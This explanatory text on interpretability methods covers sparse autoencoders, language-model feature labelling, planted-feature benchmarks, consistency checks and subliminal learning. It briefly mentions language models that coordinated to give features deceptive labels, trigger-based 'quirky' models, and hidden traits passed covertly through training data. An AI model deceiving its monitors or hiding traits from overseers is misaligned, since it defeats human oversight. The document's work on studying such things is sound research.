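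Clustering also tends to pick up whatever varies most in the representations, which may not be what the researchers want to study. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, narrowed the search with a yes-or-no question. Their classifier learns only whether a phrase names an entity, such as a person, a place, a date or a quantity, but it has to work through $N$ hidden subclasses:

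$$P(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{w_i \cdot h}\Big).$$

The answer is "yes" if at least one subclass has a high enough score $w_i \cdot h$, and each phrase belongs to the subclass with the highest score. Nobody specifies what the subclasses should be. Extra terms in the training objective encourage the classifier to use many subclasses and to assign each phrase firmly to one.

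The subclasses found with ELMo separated people from other entities, while those found with BERT grouped people with countries and nationalities. For both models, numbers up to about seven were grouped with words like "first" and "second", separately from larger numbers. Michael and colleagues could describe these groupings easily because they could compare them with labels people had already given the phrases.

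A cluster of this kind puts each input in only one group. But "Berlin" at the start of a sentence is a capital city, a German place name and a first word all at once, and a sparse autoencoder can represent these properties separately. Its encoder turns the representation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = D z + d.$$

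ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches those features off. As before, training minimises a reconstruction term plus a sparsity term, $\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses a common alternative instead of the sparsity term, keeping only the $k$ largest strengths for each input and setting the rest to zero.

Neither version of the objective refers to meaning, and the sparsity term can favour a category with an odd boundary. Suppose every word beginning with "sta" adds a direction $a$ to the representation, and "state" also adds a direction $b$. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular, with length one like all the columns of $D$. The autoencoder could represent "state" with two features of strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing halfway between $a$ and $b$ would reconstruct the word equally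 well with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the "sta" feature stays off when the word is "state".

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports such a pair of features in the language model Gemma-2-9B. One was active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". Anyone who saw only the first feature's examples would call it "words beginning with 'sta'", which wrongly includes "state", one of the most common such words.

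A feature can also combine unrelated things, so that no short name fits. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on a mixture of birds and cars and found features that were active on both. For each feature, they recorded which units inside the network were on for each image, then clustered the images by this pattern. The clusters separated birds from cars perfectly, although the clustering used no information about which images showed birds.

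Anyone can check a split between birds and cars. For less obvious splits, Norrenbrock and colleagues tested whether splitting the features improved the classifier's predictions. On ImageNet, they had the classifier list possible classes for each picture, with lists long enough to include the right class 88% of the time. After the split, the lists needed to be only 66% as long. A split can therefore be useful before anyone has named either part.

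### The clusters in BERT that matched nothing

Three annotators examined 279 of the 1,000 word clusters from BERT's final layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 clusters meaningful and could find no meaning in the other 36, or 12.9%. Many of the meaningful clusters made finer distinctions than any standard list of concepts. For example, BERT had separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for amounts of money, though both get the same standard grammatical tag. It had also grouped "housekeeper" and "maid" with "aunt" and "granny", even where the sentence didn't indicate the person's sex.

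Dalvi and colleagues also automatically compared all 1,000 clusters with existing lists of concepts. They counted a match if at least 90% of the words in a cluster had the same tag. Parts of speech matched more clusters than any other list, but only 30%.

They sorted the clusters that matched nothing into three kinds. Some combined two known concepts, such as singular and plural nouns for food and plants. Others, such as a cluster of compound words, were easy for a person to describe but had no counterpart on the lists. They called the rest uninterpretable.

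*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) repeated the comparison with several models. The share of clusters without a match ranged from 27.6% to 56.4%, but most of these unmatched clusters could be explained by a combination of three known concepts. Allowing three concepts makes the test easy to pass, because singular nouns, plural nouns and names together make up much of any news article. Some clusters would probably have passed whatever their words had in common.

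The share of unmatched clusters is therefore a poor measure of how many categories are unfamiliar to people. The 36 clusters in which the annotators found no meaning are more likely to be such categories. Dalvi and colleagues think it plausible that BERT learns relations between words that people cannot comprehend. But the clustering method assigns every word to a cluster, and a cluster of leftover words would also look meaningless to an annotator.

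### Names from people

People usually name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for six image models. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model's final representation. For each feature, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly, heat maps showing where in those images it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it as much as possible. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

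Earlier studies showed people images that activated a feature strongly and weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues found that people can often answer correctly without understanding the feature. When they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which contain almost no information about the feature, people were still right 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another. People could rule out an image by working out what the feature did not respond to, but the new tasks offer no second image to rule out.

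In the table, the location score is 50 for a click on a spot of average activation and 100 for a click on the strongest spot. Plausibility measures how well people's descriptions fit the most active parts of the images, as scored by a model trained on captioned pictures. Chance plausibility is about 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

| Model | Trained on | Location | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
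|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |

People understood ViT-B's features better than those of the last four models by all three measures, although those models are newer, more versatile and about the same size. Colin and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but which people cannot easily understand.

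There are also more ordinary explanations. ViT-B learned from labels that people had chosen, so its features should follow human categories more closely. Across the six models, the location score was also higher when feature activity was more tightly confined to one part of the image (rank correlation 0.91). A feature that responds to the whole image is hard to point to, even if it represents something familiar, such as fog.

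People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they clicked on them least accurately and agreed least about their meaning. People may not realise that they don't recognise a category, and may give it the nearest familiar name. Comparing the names that several people chose would often expose the problem, but not if they all chose the same wrong name, as happened with the domestic ferrets in ImageNet.

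Comparing a model's features with object parts that annotators have already marked is of limited help in checking them. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a feature for ships' masts, which the annotators had not marked, and one for the pale stripe on some dogs' faces, which was finer than the annotations. They instead measured whether DINOv2 gives similar representations to the parts of different images that activate a feature. This measure doesn't need a list of human concepts, and it correlated with how interpretable users found the features. But it cannot supply a name, and a high score for a feature that nobody recognises might only mean that two networks share an unfamiliar category.

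### Descriptions from another language model

A sparse autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to examine one by one, so researchers have language models describe them. One model, the *explainer*, is given passages on which a feature is active and describes what they have in common. Another, the *scorer*, is given the description but not the feature's activity, and tries to predict when the feature is active.

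For the *detection score*, the scorer receives a mixture of passages and must identify which ones activate the feature. Suppose the description is "mathematical terms" and five of ten passages activate the feature. If the scorer picks four of those five and none of the others, it is right about nine passages, for a score of 0.9. The *fuzz score* tests the description on individual words. Some passages have the activating words marked and others have random words marked, and the scorer must tell which is which. The *embedding score* needs no scorer. It is the AUROC obtained by ranking the passages by their similarity to the description.

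In all three, the right answers come from the feature's measured activity, so nobody has to recognise the category. A language model might describe a pattern that people had missed, and a good score on new passages would be evidence that the description was right.

A description can also score well on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and fail on the rest. Suppose that a feature is active on 100 passages. The 20 that activate it most strongly are about mathematics, and the other 80 are legal contracts. An explainer that is shown only the top 20 will write "mathematics". A scorer tested on those 20 and 20 unrelated passages could get them all right. But on all 100 active passages and 100 unrelated ones, it would find only 20 of the active ones. It would be right about 120 of the 200 passages, and the score would fall from 1 to 0.6.

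Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing five passages from each of four levels of activity, but this doesn't help with exceptions. The description "words beginning with 'sta'" fits every passage that activates the "sta" feature in Gemma. It also fits passages whose only such word is "state", which don't activate the feature. If these make up one in a hundred of the inactive passages, the detection score will still be 0.995.

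For an unfamiliar category, a low score is also ambiguous. The feature may have no coherent meaning, the explainer may have missed the pattern, or the pattern may be hard to express in words. The DECODE system helps experts find the causes of such failures. Kim and colleagues tested it on 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B, each with descriptions from three language models. They treat agreement between the three as a sign of reliability, but they acknowledge that the models may share biases and cite a study in which language models coordinated to give features deceptive labels.

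Three experts used the system to sort the features into five groups: features that were well described, features whose description missed a pattern in spelling, features whose description missed a pattern in context, features that split a concept arbitrarily with another feature (like the "sta" feature), and "noisy" features, whose examples had no coherent pattern. Each expert made 138 to 168 judgements in about two hours, and a classifier extended these to all the features. By this method, 45–51% of the features were well described and 43–46% were noisy.

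To estimate accuracy, one of the paper's authors labelled by hand the 233 features for which at least one expert had chosen a final group. The author did not see the experts' labels but consulted the reasons another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave for its own labels. The paper states that this reference set reflects the author's interpretation and is not independent ground truth.

Each group's score combines the share of features assigned to the group that belong there with the share of the group's true members that were found. The overall score is the average of the five group scores, weighted equally.

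| Source of the labels | Agreement with the author (0–1) |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, including the classifier's labels | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert, hand-labelled features only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, classifier's labels only | 0.23–0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The combined experts did much better than any single expert, mainly because every feature in the reference set had a label from at least one expert, so the classifier's labels were no longer needed. The classifier's poor results also make the percentages for all 16,384 features uncertain. People and automatic scoring differed most clearly on features the author considered noisy. The experts identified 67–87% of these as noisy, while automatic scoring identified only 10% and rated 58% as well described.

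Here too, "noisy" means that a person found no pattern in a sample of passages. If a feature had a coherent meaning that the author could not see, the reference label would be wrong, and an expert who saw the meaning would get a lower score. Kim and colleagues recommend retraining the autoencoder to deal with noisy features, or filtering them out. This may be right for most of them, but it would also remove any coherent category that people cannot recognise. Discarding every protein feature that matched no database entry would carry a similar risk.

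One expert changed their mind about a feature for which the explainers had suggested the description "missing". The expert read this description first, found few examples that fitted and rejected it, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and decided that it was right. Kim and colleagues attribute the change to *anchoring*, the tendency to stick too closely to the first suggestion one hears. But the suggestion may equally have helped the expert to notice a real pattern, and it can be hard to tell these two effects apart. Testing the description on new passages could help to settle whether the pattern is real, and another expert asked for a way to type in text and see whether a feature became active.

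### Giving the category a new word

A familiar name can mislead even when it fits most of the examples. Researchers at OpenAI gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a unit in a language model that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. In their paper on the limits of our existing vocabulary, Hewitt and colleagues say they would prefer a new word such as *sentiment*$_M$, where $M$ stands for machine, as a reminder that the category probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. They argue that people tend to look for human-like concepts in models, and that a new word makes this bias less likely.

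A new word lets people refer to a category, but they may still not understand it. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that a useful word has to apply in many situations yet still be specific enough to be informative. A name for one exact pattern of activity would be used too rarely to be worth learning.

Their group later taught new words to a language model. Before a model processes a word, it replaces the word with a list of numbers called an *embedding*. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) added a new word $c$ to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. The researchers copied the embedding of an unrelated word to create the new word's embedding $e_c$, then trained only $e_c$.

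Each training prompt $x_i$ consisted of a question followed by "Give me a $c$ answer", and was paired with an answer $y_i$ that had the intended property, such as being one sentence long. In its simplest form, the training minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i; e_c),$$

which makes the intended answers more probable when the new word is in the prompt. The researchers got better results from a version that also trained the model to prefer these answers to its usual ones.

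They trained words for seven properties, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers, and measured success by

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of the training answers} - \text{usual score}}.$$

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the one-sentence word averaged 1.2. That word closed 98% of the gap, and the average for the seven words was 92%.

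### Asking the model what the word means

The researchers then asked Gemma what its new words meant, although its training had included no descriptions of them. It described wrong-answer responses as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". When they asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence responses, its list included "lack".

Hewitt and colleagues checked suggestions like this by putting them in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring the effect. "Give me a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap. It also reduced the median for another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because it affects models much as the new word does, but the two seem unrelated to people.

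Longer descriptions usually worked better than single synonyms. Across the seven properties, they closed an average of 83% of the gap, compared with 39% for the best single synonym. But for one new word, which made Gemma use the word "like" very often, the description closed only 32% of the gap.

Gemini wrote these longer descriptions by summarising Gemma's replies to 12 questions about each word, so they were not purely Gemma's own descriptions. Gemma's prompt contained the new word, which could have affected the replies themselves. If a word made the replies very short, for example, Gemini could have inferred this from their length. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like".

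Someone who doesn't recognise a category can still run this test, as long as they can measure the category's effect on the answers. But the test shows only that a description has the same effect on the model as the new word, not that it would give a person the right idea. "Lack" does reasonably well, but would mislead anyone who took it as an explanation. A correct description could also fail the test if the model couldn't follow it.

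All seven properties had ordinary names before the experiment began. Another experiment came closer to an unfamiliar category by training a word for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. People would find it very hard to identify these answers by reading them. Gemma produced such an answer 67% of the time when the prompt contained the new word and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. People can therefore use a word to control a model even if they could not tell which answers the word describes.

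The same approach might help with an unexplained cluster. Researchers could train a new word on some of the texts in the cluster, ask the model to describe the word, and test whether the description picks out the remaining texts.

### Reading what the model is ready to say

Researchers can also train a model to take a representation as input and answer questions about it, as the reporter does in the vault example. The same difficulty arises, because the model might give the closest familiar answer for an unfamiliar category, and nobody could correct it.

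In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding concepts that a language model is already prepared to put into words, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens is named after the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input. According to Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, it measures how an activation inside the model affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. The researchers call the representations it identifies the J-space.

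In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is active in the J-space of its model Claude, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. This is better evidence about the concept's role than a probe can provide.

However, the J-space is not involved in most of what the model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. When the researchers prevented Claude from using it, Claude still interacted normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. The lens may therefore miss a category that matters only in these more automatic processes.

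Even within the J-space, some categories may have no word in the model's vocabulary. For these categories, the lens would presumably give an overseer only several loosely related words, much as Gemma produced "absence", "no" and "lack" for one-sentence answers.

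## How can an interpretation be tested when people cannot check the cases?

Several tests work even if nobody can recognise the category, but each checks only part of an interpretation. Researchers can plant known categories and see whether a method finds them, or change a model's representation and observe the effect on its output. They can also look for contradictions among a model's answers, compare separately trained models, or take expensive measurements on a few well-chosen cases.

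### Planting the answers

Researchers can test an interpretability method on a model or dataset that they built to contain categories they chose in advance. They run the method without using that information, then compare its findings with the chosen categories. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to build such models. One is to convert a simple program into a network's weights, so that the network carries out exactly that program. The other is to train a conventional network while forcing chosen parts of it to play chosen roles. The "quirky" language models that answer wrongly when the prompt contains "Bob" are a looser version of this, because their makers built in the behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it.

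Sparse autoencoders have mostly done badly on tests with planted answers. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, casts doubt on their usefulness for finding variables that a model is already known to use. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead planted features in artificial data. The features were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each artificial representation was the sum of about 20 of them at random strengths. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on the data, setting the number of features and the number active at once to the true values.

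When all the planted features were equally common, three of the designs reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the data, which would normally count as reasonably good. But one of the three found only 3 of the 3,200 features, even though a learned direction needed only a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a planted one to count as a match. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, found 99.9% of the planted features. The data therefore contained enough information to recover the features, but the other designs learned a different way to reproduce the data.

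In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times rarer than others. All four designs reproduced 71% of the variation, but the fourth found 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, and nearly all of those were the most common ones. This is a bad sign for oversight, since an overseer may care most about a category that a model rarely uses. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly concludes from theory and simulation that full recovery generally requires very few of the true features to be active at once.

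Researchers can also use planted features to identify a bad scoring method. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes an "oracle" built with the true directions and deliberately damaged autoencoders, such as one with random weights. If a benchmark gives the oracle and the damaged autoencoders similar scores, it isn't measuring whether a method has found the right features.

Nowak (2026) reports one of the more successful recoveries in *AllotNet*, though with a small statistical model rather than a deep network. AllotNet models how people decide who should receive scarce humanitarian aid. Before training it, Nowak specified a simulated population with eight moral types, each giving different weights to seven ethical criteria. Software then generated about 98 million usable choices by members of this population, and the model learned to predict them without being given anyone's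 type.

AllotNet ranked the seven criteria correctly by importance for the population as a whole. It also sorted the simulated participants into eight groups. With each group named after its most common type, 83.5% of about 4.5 million sessions were in the right group. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that match only by chance, was 0.671. Nowak had set the pass mark at 0.25.

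All 16 checks that Nowak specified in advance passed, but some were easy to pass. One was supposed to show that one group of sessions gave better estimates than another, but it would have passed even if the first group's estimates had been slightly worse. Nowak counts this check's result as a null finding.

The main weakness is that AllotNet had the same form as the simulated population. Both add up weighted criteria, and AllotNet's eight components match the number of types in the population. Nowak acknowledges that the test therefore does not show how the model would handle people who reason in some other way, and that the model might miss differences weaker than the planted ones. Another possible problem is that the simulation also gave each type its own habits, such as how often its members skip a question, and AllotNet received each participant's share of skipped questions. It could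 have sorted people partly by these habits, using them as a proxy for moral type.

When a method is tested on planted categories, failure is better evidence than success of how it will do on categories that nobody planted. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in representations of 768 numbers. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a broader one is, as a feature for golden retrievers would depend on one for dogs. Every feature is a direction, which is what sparse autoencoders assume. They argue that a sparse autoencoder design that fails under these favourable conditions has little chance of working on a real language model. None of the designs they tested was perfect.

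They also argue that their results match those from real models. For example, the design that best recovered the planted features was poor at reproducing the representations, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses on language models. This is a good reason to use planted data for comparing designs. But the scores on real models come from tasks such as reading out concepts that people have labelled, so the match is only weak evidence about categories that people don't have, which might not be single directions.

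### Changing the representation

An interpretation often implies that a model uses a certain feature. To test this, an experimenter can change the representation while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the original representation, $v$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If $v$ supposedly makes the hand X-ray network answer "male", then adding more of it should raise the probability of that answer. Nobody needs to be able to see the feature in an X-ray. The experimenter compares the effect with that of random directions of the same length, and keeps $\alpha$ moderate, since a large change can produce a representation unlike any that a real image would.

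A positive result shows that the direction affects the output, but the name given to it may still be wrong. Suppose the network's score for "male" is $u \cdot h + b$, where $u$ is a direction of length one. After the change, the score is

$$u \cdot h' + b = (u \cdot h + b) + \alpha\,(u \cdot v).$$

The effect depends only on how far $v$ points along $u$. Let $v$ also have length one, at an angle of 60° to $u$. Then $v = 0.5u + 0.87w$, where $w$ is a direction at right angles to $u$ that has no effect on this score. Adding $v$ therefore changes the score half as much as adding $u$, and doubling $\alpha$ makes the two changes equal.

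Suppose someone names $v$ by looking at the X-rays that activate it most. If $u$ and $w$ vary independently and equally across the images, $w$ accounts for three quarters of the variation in the feature's activity. The person will probably name the feature after what $w$ represents, perhaps the brightness of the image. If the experiment then changes the network's prediction, it will seem to confirm that the network uses brightness to predict sex, although the whole effect came through $u$. One of the truth probes described earlier had a related problem, since its direction changed a model's answers but classified new statements poorly.

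Korznikov and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders can pass intervention tests without having learned their features properly. They compared autoencoders fully trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. On a benchmark of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Language models' descriptions of the features scored 0.87 for the partly random versions and 0.90 for the fully trained ones.

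One likely reason is that each autoencoder had 73,728 directions for a representation of only 2,304 numbers. With so many directions, some combination can produce almost any change, even if the individual directions mean nothing. Not all of the versions were completely random, which makes the comparison slightly less damning. In one version, training could move each direction until its cosine similarity with its starting value fell to 0.8, which left 36% of its squared length free to be learned. Still, a successful edit made with a large set of features is poor evidence that any one of them is a real unit inside the model.

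Testing an interpretation by intervention also depends on people understanding the output. If adding a direction makes a model write insecure code, a programmer can confirm that the code is insecure. But if it makes a chess program prefer different moves that people understand no better than the original ones, the experimenter learns little more than that the direction affects which moves the program chooses.

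### Looking for contradictions

People can sometimes prove that a model has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. The chance that Argentina gets through the group stage must then be at least 50%. If the forecaster puts that chance at 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament.

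In general, a check needs a relation $P$ between inputs and a relation $Q$ between the correct answers, such that $P$ guarantees $Q$. A model $f$ is consistent if, for all inputs,

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots\big).$$

Fluri and colleagues applied this to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. People can't reliably say what the rating should be, but they know that some pairs of positions must have the same one. The researchers used four rules:

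- Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and castling is impossible.
- Swapping the two players' positions makes no difference to the player whose turn it is.
- A forced move, where only one move is legal, leaves the rating unchanged.
- So does the best move, apart from a small effect of the game being closer to its end.

The table gives the share of tests in which two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a certain amount.

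| Rule | Positions tested | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing a forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could force checkmate. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven.

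The rates for different rules aren't directly comparable. For rotations and reflections, the researchers tried seven versions of each board and kept the largest difference, so each position had more chances to fail. They also drew these positions at random, whereas the others came from a database of games.

The same method could be used with the hand X-rays. Both hands belong to the same person, so a network that predicts a different sex for each must be wrong about one of them. If this happens with 10% of patients, at least 5% of all the network's answers are wrong, and this can be worked out without looking up anyone's sex. But as with labellers who agree, both answers could be wrong for the other 90% of patients, so the error rate could be as high as 95%.

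Passing a consistency check is therefore much weaker evidence than failing one. A chess program that rated every position at zero would satisfy all four rules. A network that recognised the hospital rather than the patient would treat both hands alike if the same hospital had X-rayed them. A human simulator would be about as consistent as a careful person.

Another difficulty with unfamiliar categories is knowing which rules apply. The rules of chess guarantee that a reflected board is equivalent to the original, but a reflected chest X-ray has the heart on the wrong side, so a network may be right to respond differently to it. If people have no idea what a category represents, they can't be sure which changes to the input should leave it unaffected. They can still test a proposed name. If someone claims that a feature represents the number of people in a photograph, the feature shouldn't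 respond when the photograph gets slightly darker, and a response would count against the name.

### Comparing separately trained models

Some researchers expect capable models to develop similar representations because they all learn about the same world. If so, a category that appears in several models is less likely to be an accident of one model's training. To look for such categories, researchers can run two models on the same inputs and match features that respond to the same inputs, even if no one understands those features.

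This comparison depends on how reliably the method finds features. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which the features found by sparse autoencoders depended heavily on the settings and on the random numbers used to start training. So a feature may fail to reappear even if both models make the distinction.

Agreement between separately trained models can also be misleading. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 sparse autoencoders on planted features from separate random starts, and all of them reached the same kind of wrong solution. The autoencoders reproduced the data almost perfectly, but their directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest planted feature, and they used about ten times too many features at once. Without planted features to compare against, researchers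 might have taken the consistent results as confirmation.

Two models can also agree because they have the same training data. For example, networks trained on the same X-rays may all learn to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Training the networks on different data would solve this problem, but models can also share a signal that nobody would find by reading their data.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.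 When asked for its favourite animal, the student is sometimes much more likely than before to say "cat". *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) classes this as *covert influence*, in which a human reader or a language model acting as a judge can see at most a faint trace of the preference in the training data.

A common explanation starts from the fact that teacher and student begin with the same weights. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out the geometry. Call the original weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's be $\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon d$, where $d$ is a direction of length one. If training on the numbers moves the student's weights by $\delta$, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

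$$\|\theta_0 + \delta - \theta_T\|^2 - \|\theta_0 - \theta_T\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 - 2\varepsilon\,(\delta \cdot d).$$

In a model with only two weights, with $\varepsilon = 1$, $d = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = (0.3, 0.4)$, the student's squared distance from the teacher changes by $0.25 - 0.6 = -0.35$. The student has moved closer to the teacher, even though it moved further at right angles to $d$ than along it. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers can therefore also pick up some of the teacher's other traits. In a model that started from different weights, the same direction $d$ would generally have a different effect, so there is less reason to expect a trait to transfer.

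Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. More recent results are less clear. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the experiment with many small language models. For each setting, they also trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. The table covers the Pythia models, and a transfer counts as clear if the student favoured the animal more than every control did.

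| Teacher's and student's original models | Clear transfers | Median gain in the clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the percentage-point increase in the probability of naming the animal. All four rates were well above chance, so the same starting weights are not strictly necessary, though they make a great difference in this experiment. When students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word instead of from its numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. But that list includes probabilities for the names of animals, so the signal was less well hidden.

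Part of the hidden signal in the numbers was also simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher began a reply with each number, then generated random lists with the same frequencies. In the Pythia models, these lists produced 40–92% of the original transfer. In the OLMo models, they produced only 5–36%. So in some models, a count would reveal much of what people can't see by reading the lists, although someone would have to know to do it.

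Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. They found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and usually weakened or disappeared when the prompt's opening instructions differed between training and testing. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same instructions and in 12.9% with none. Tang and colleagues, however, got transfer when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model.

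Nief and colleagues also intervened on the hidden preference. They copied part of the internal activity of a student that had acquired the preference into the original model, which then showed it too. This is good evidence that the copied activity carries the preference. The researchers could recognise the preference because the model's answers named an animal. If people had no word for the trait, the same experiment would have produced a change that nobody could describe.

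Because of subliminal learning, agreement between related models is weak evidence that they have learned a real category. Two copies of one model, or a model and another trained on its output, may respond to the same pattern because of their common origin, even if the pattern corresponds to nothing outside them. Agreement is more informative when the models had different starting weights and different data, and neither learned from the other. This can be hard to establish because developers often train models on other models' output, and even published records can be wrong. Tang and colleagues had to train new models after discovering that a set released as having different random starting weights did not have them.

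### Measuring where interpretations disagree

If two interpretations predict different outputs from a model, the easiest test is to run the model on cases where the predictions differ. Interpretations can also disagree about the world outside the model. In the nanobody study, for example, the amino acids that some features marked might make a nanobody more stable or might just be common in stable ones. A laboratory could find out by replacing marked amino acids and measuring the melting temperatures again.

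Replacing almost any amino acid may do some damage, so a fair test needs a comparison. The laboratory could make two altered versions of each nanobody, replacing a marked amino acid in one and an unmarked amino acid in the other, and record which version loses more stability. If the marked amino acids have no special effect, the version with a marked one replaced should lose more in about half of the pairs. Suppose that, if they do matter, it would lose more in 80% of the pairs.

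The number of nanobodies needed depends on how much risk of error is acceptable. A common choice is a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, counting errors in both directions, and a 90% chance of detecting a real one. A standard approximation gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 1.28\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.8 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 25.$$

The numbers 1.96 and 1.28 come from the normal curve and correspond to the two risks. With 25 nanobodies, the laboratory would reject an even split if the marked amino acids lost more in at least 18 cases, or in at most 7. The exact chance of detecting a true rate of 80% is 89%, close to the target. Detecting a smaller effect would require many more nanobodies, about 260 for a true rate of 60%.

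Choosing between two descriptions of a category takes far fewer measurements if they are made only on inputs where the descriptions disagree. If two descriptions give the same answer on 95% of inputs, and the first is right on 80% of the rest and the second on 20%, their overall accuracy differs by only three percentage points. Someone who measured inputs at random would need about 500 to find 25 on which the descriptions disagree, and the other 475 would not help to choose between them. A computer can find the disagreements before anyone measures anything, since it only has to compare the two predictions. Fluri and colleagues used a similar search for contradictions in Leela's ratings, and found up to nine times as many as by random sampling.

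A deliberate search for cases where the two descriptions disagree finds unusual cases, so the description that does better on them might do no better on ordinary inputs, where the two agree and could both be wrong. The measurement must also be independent of both descriptions, as a melting temperature is, which rules out the opinion of experts who already favour one of them.

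## Can several interpretations fit all the evidence?

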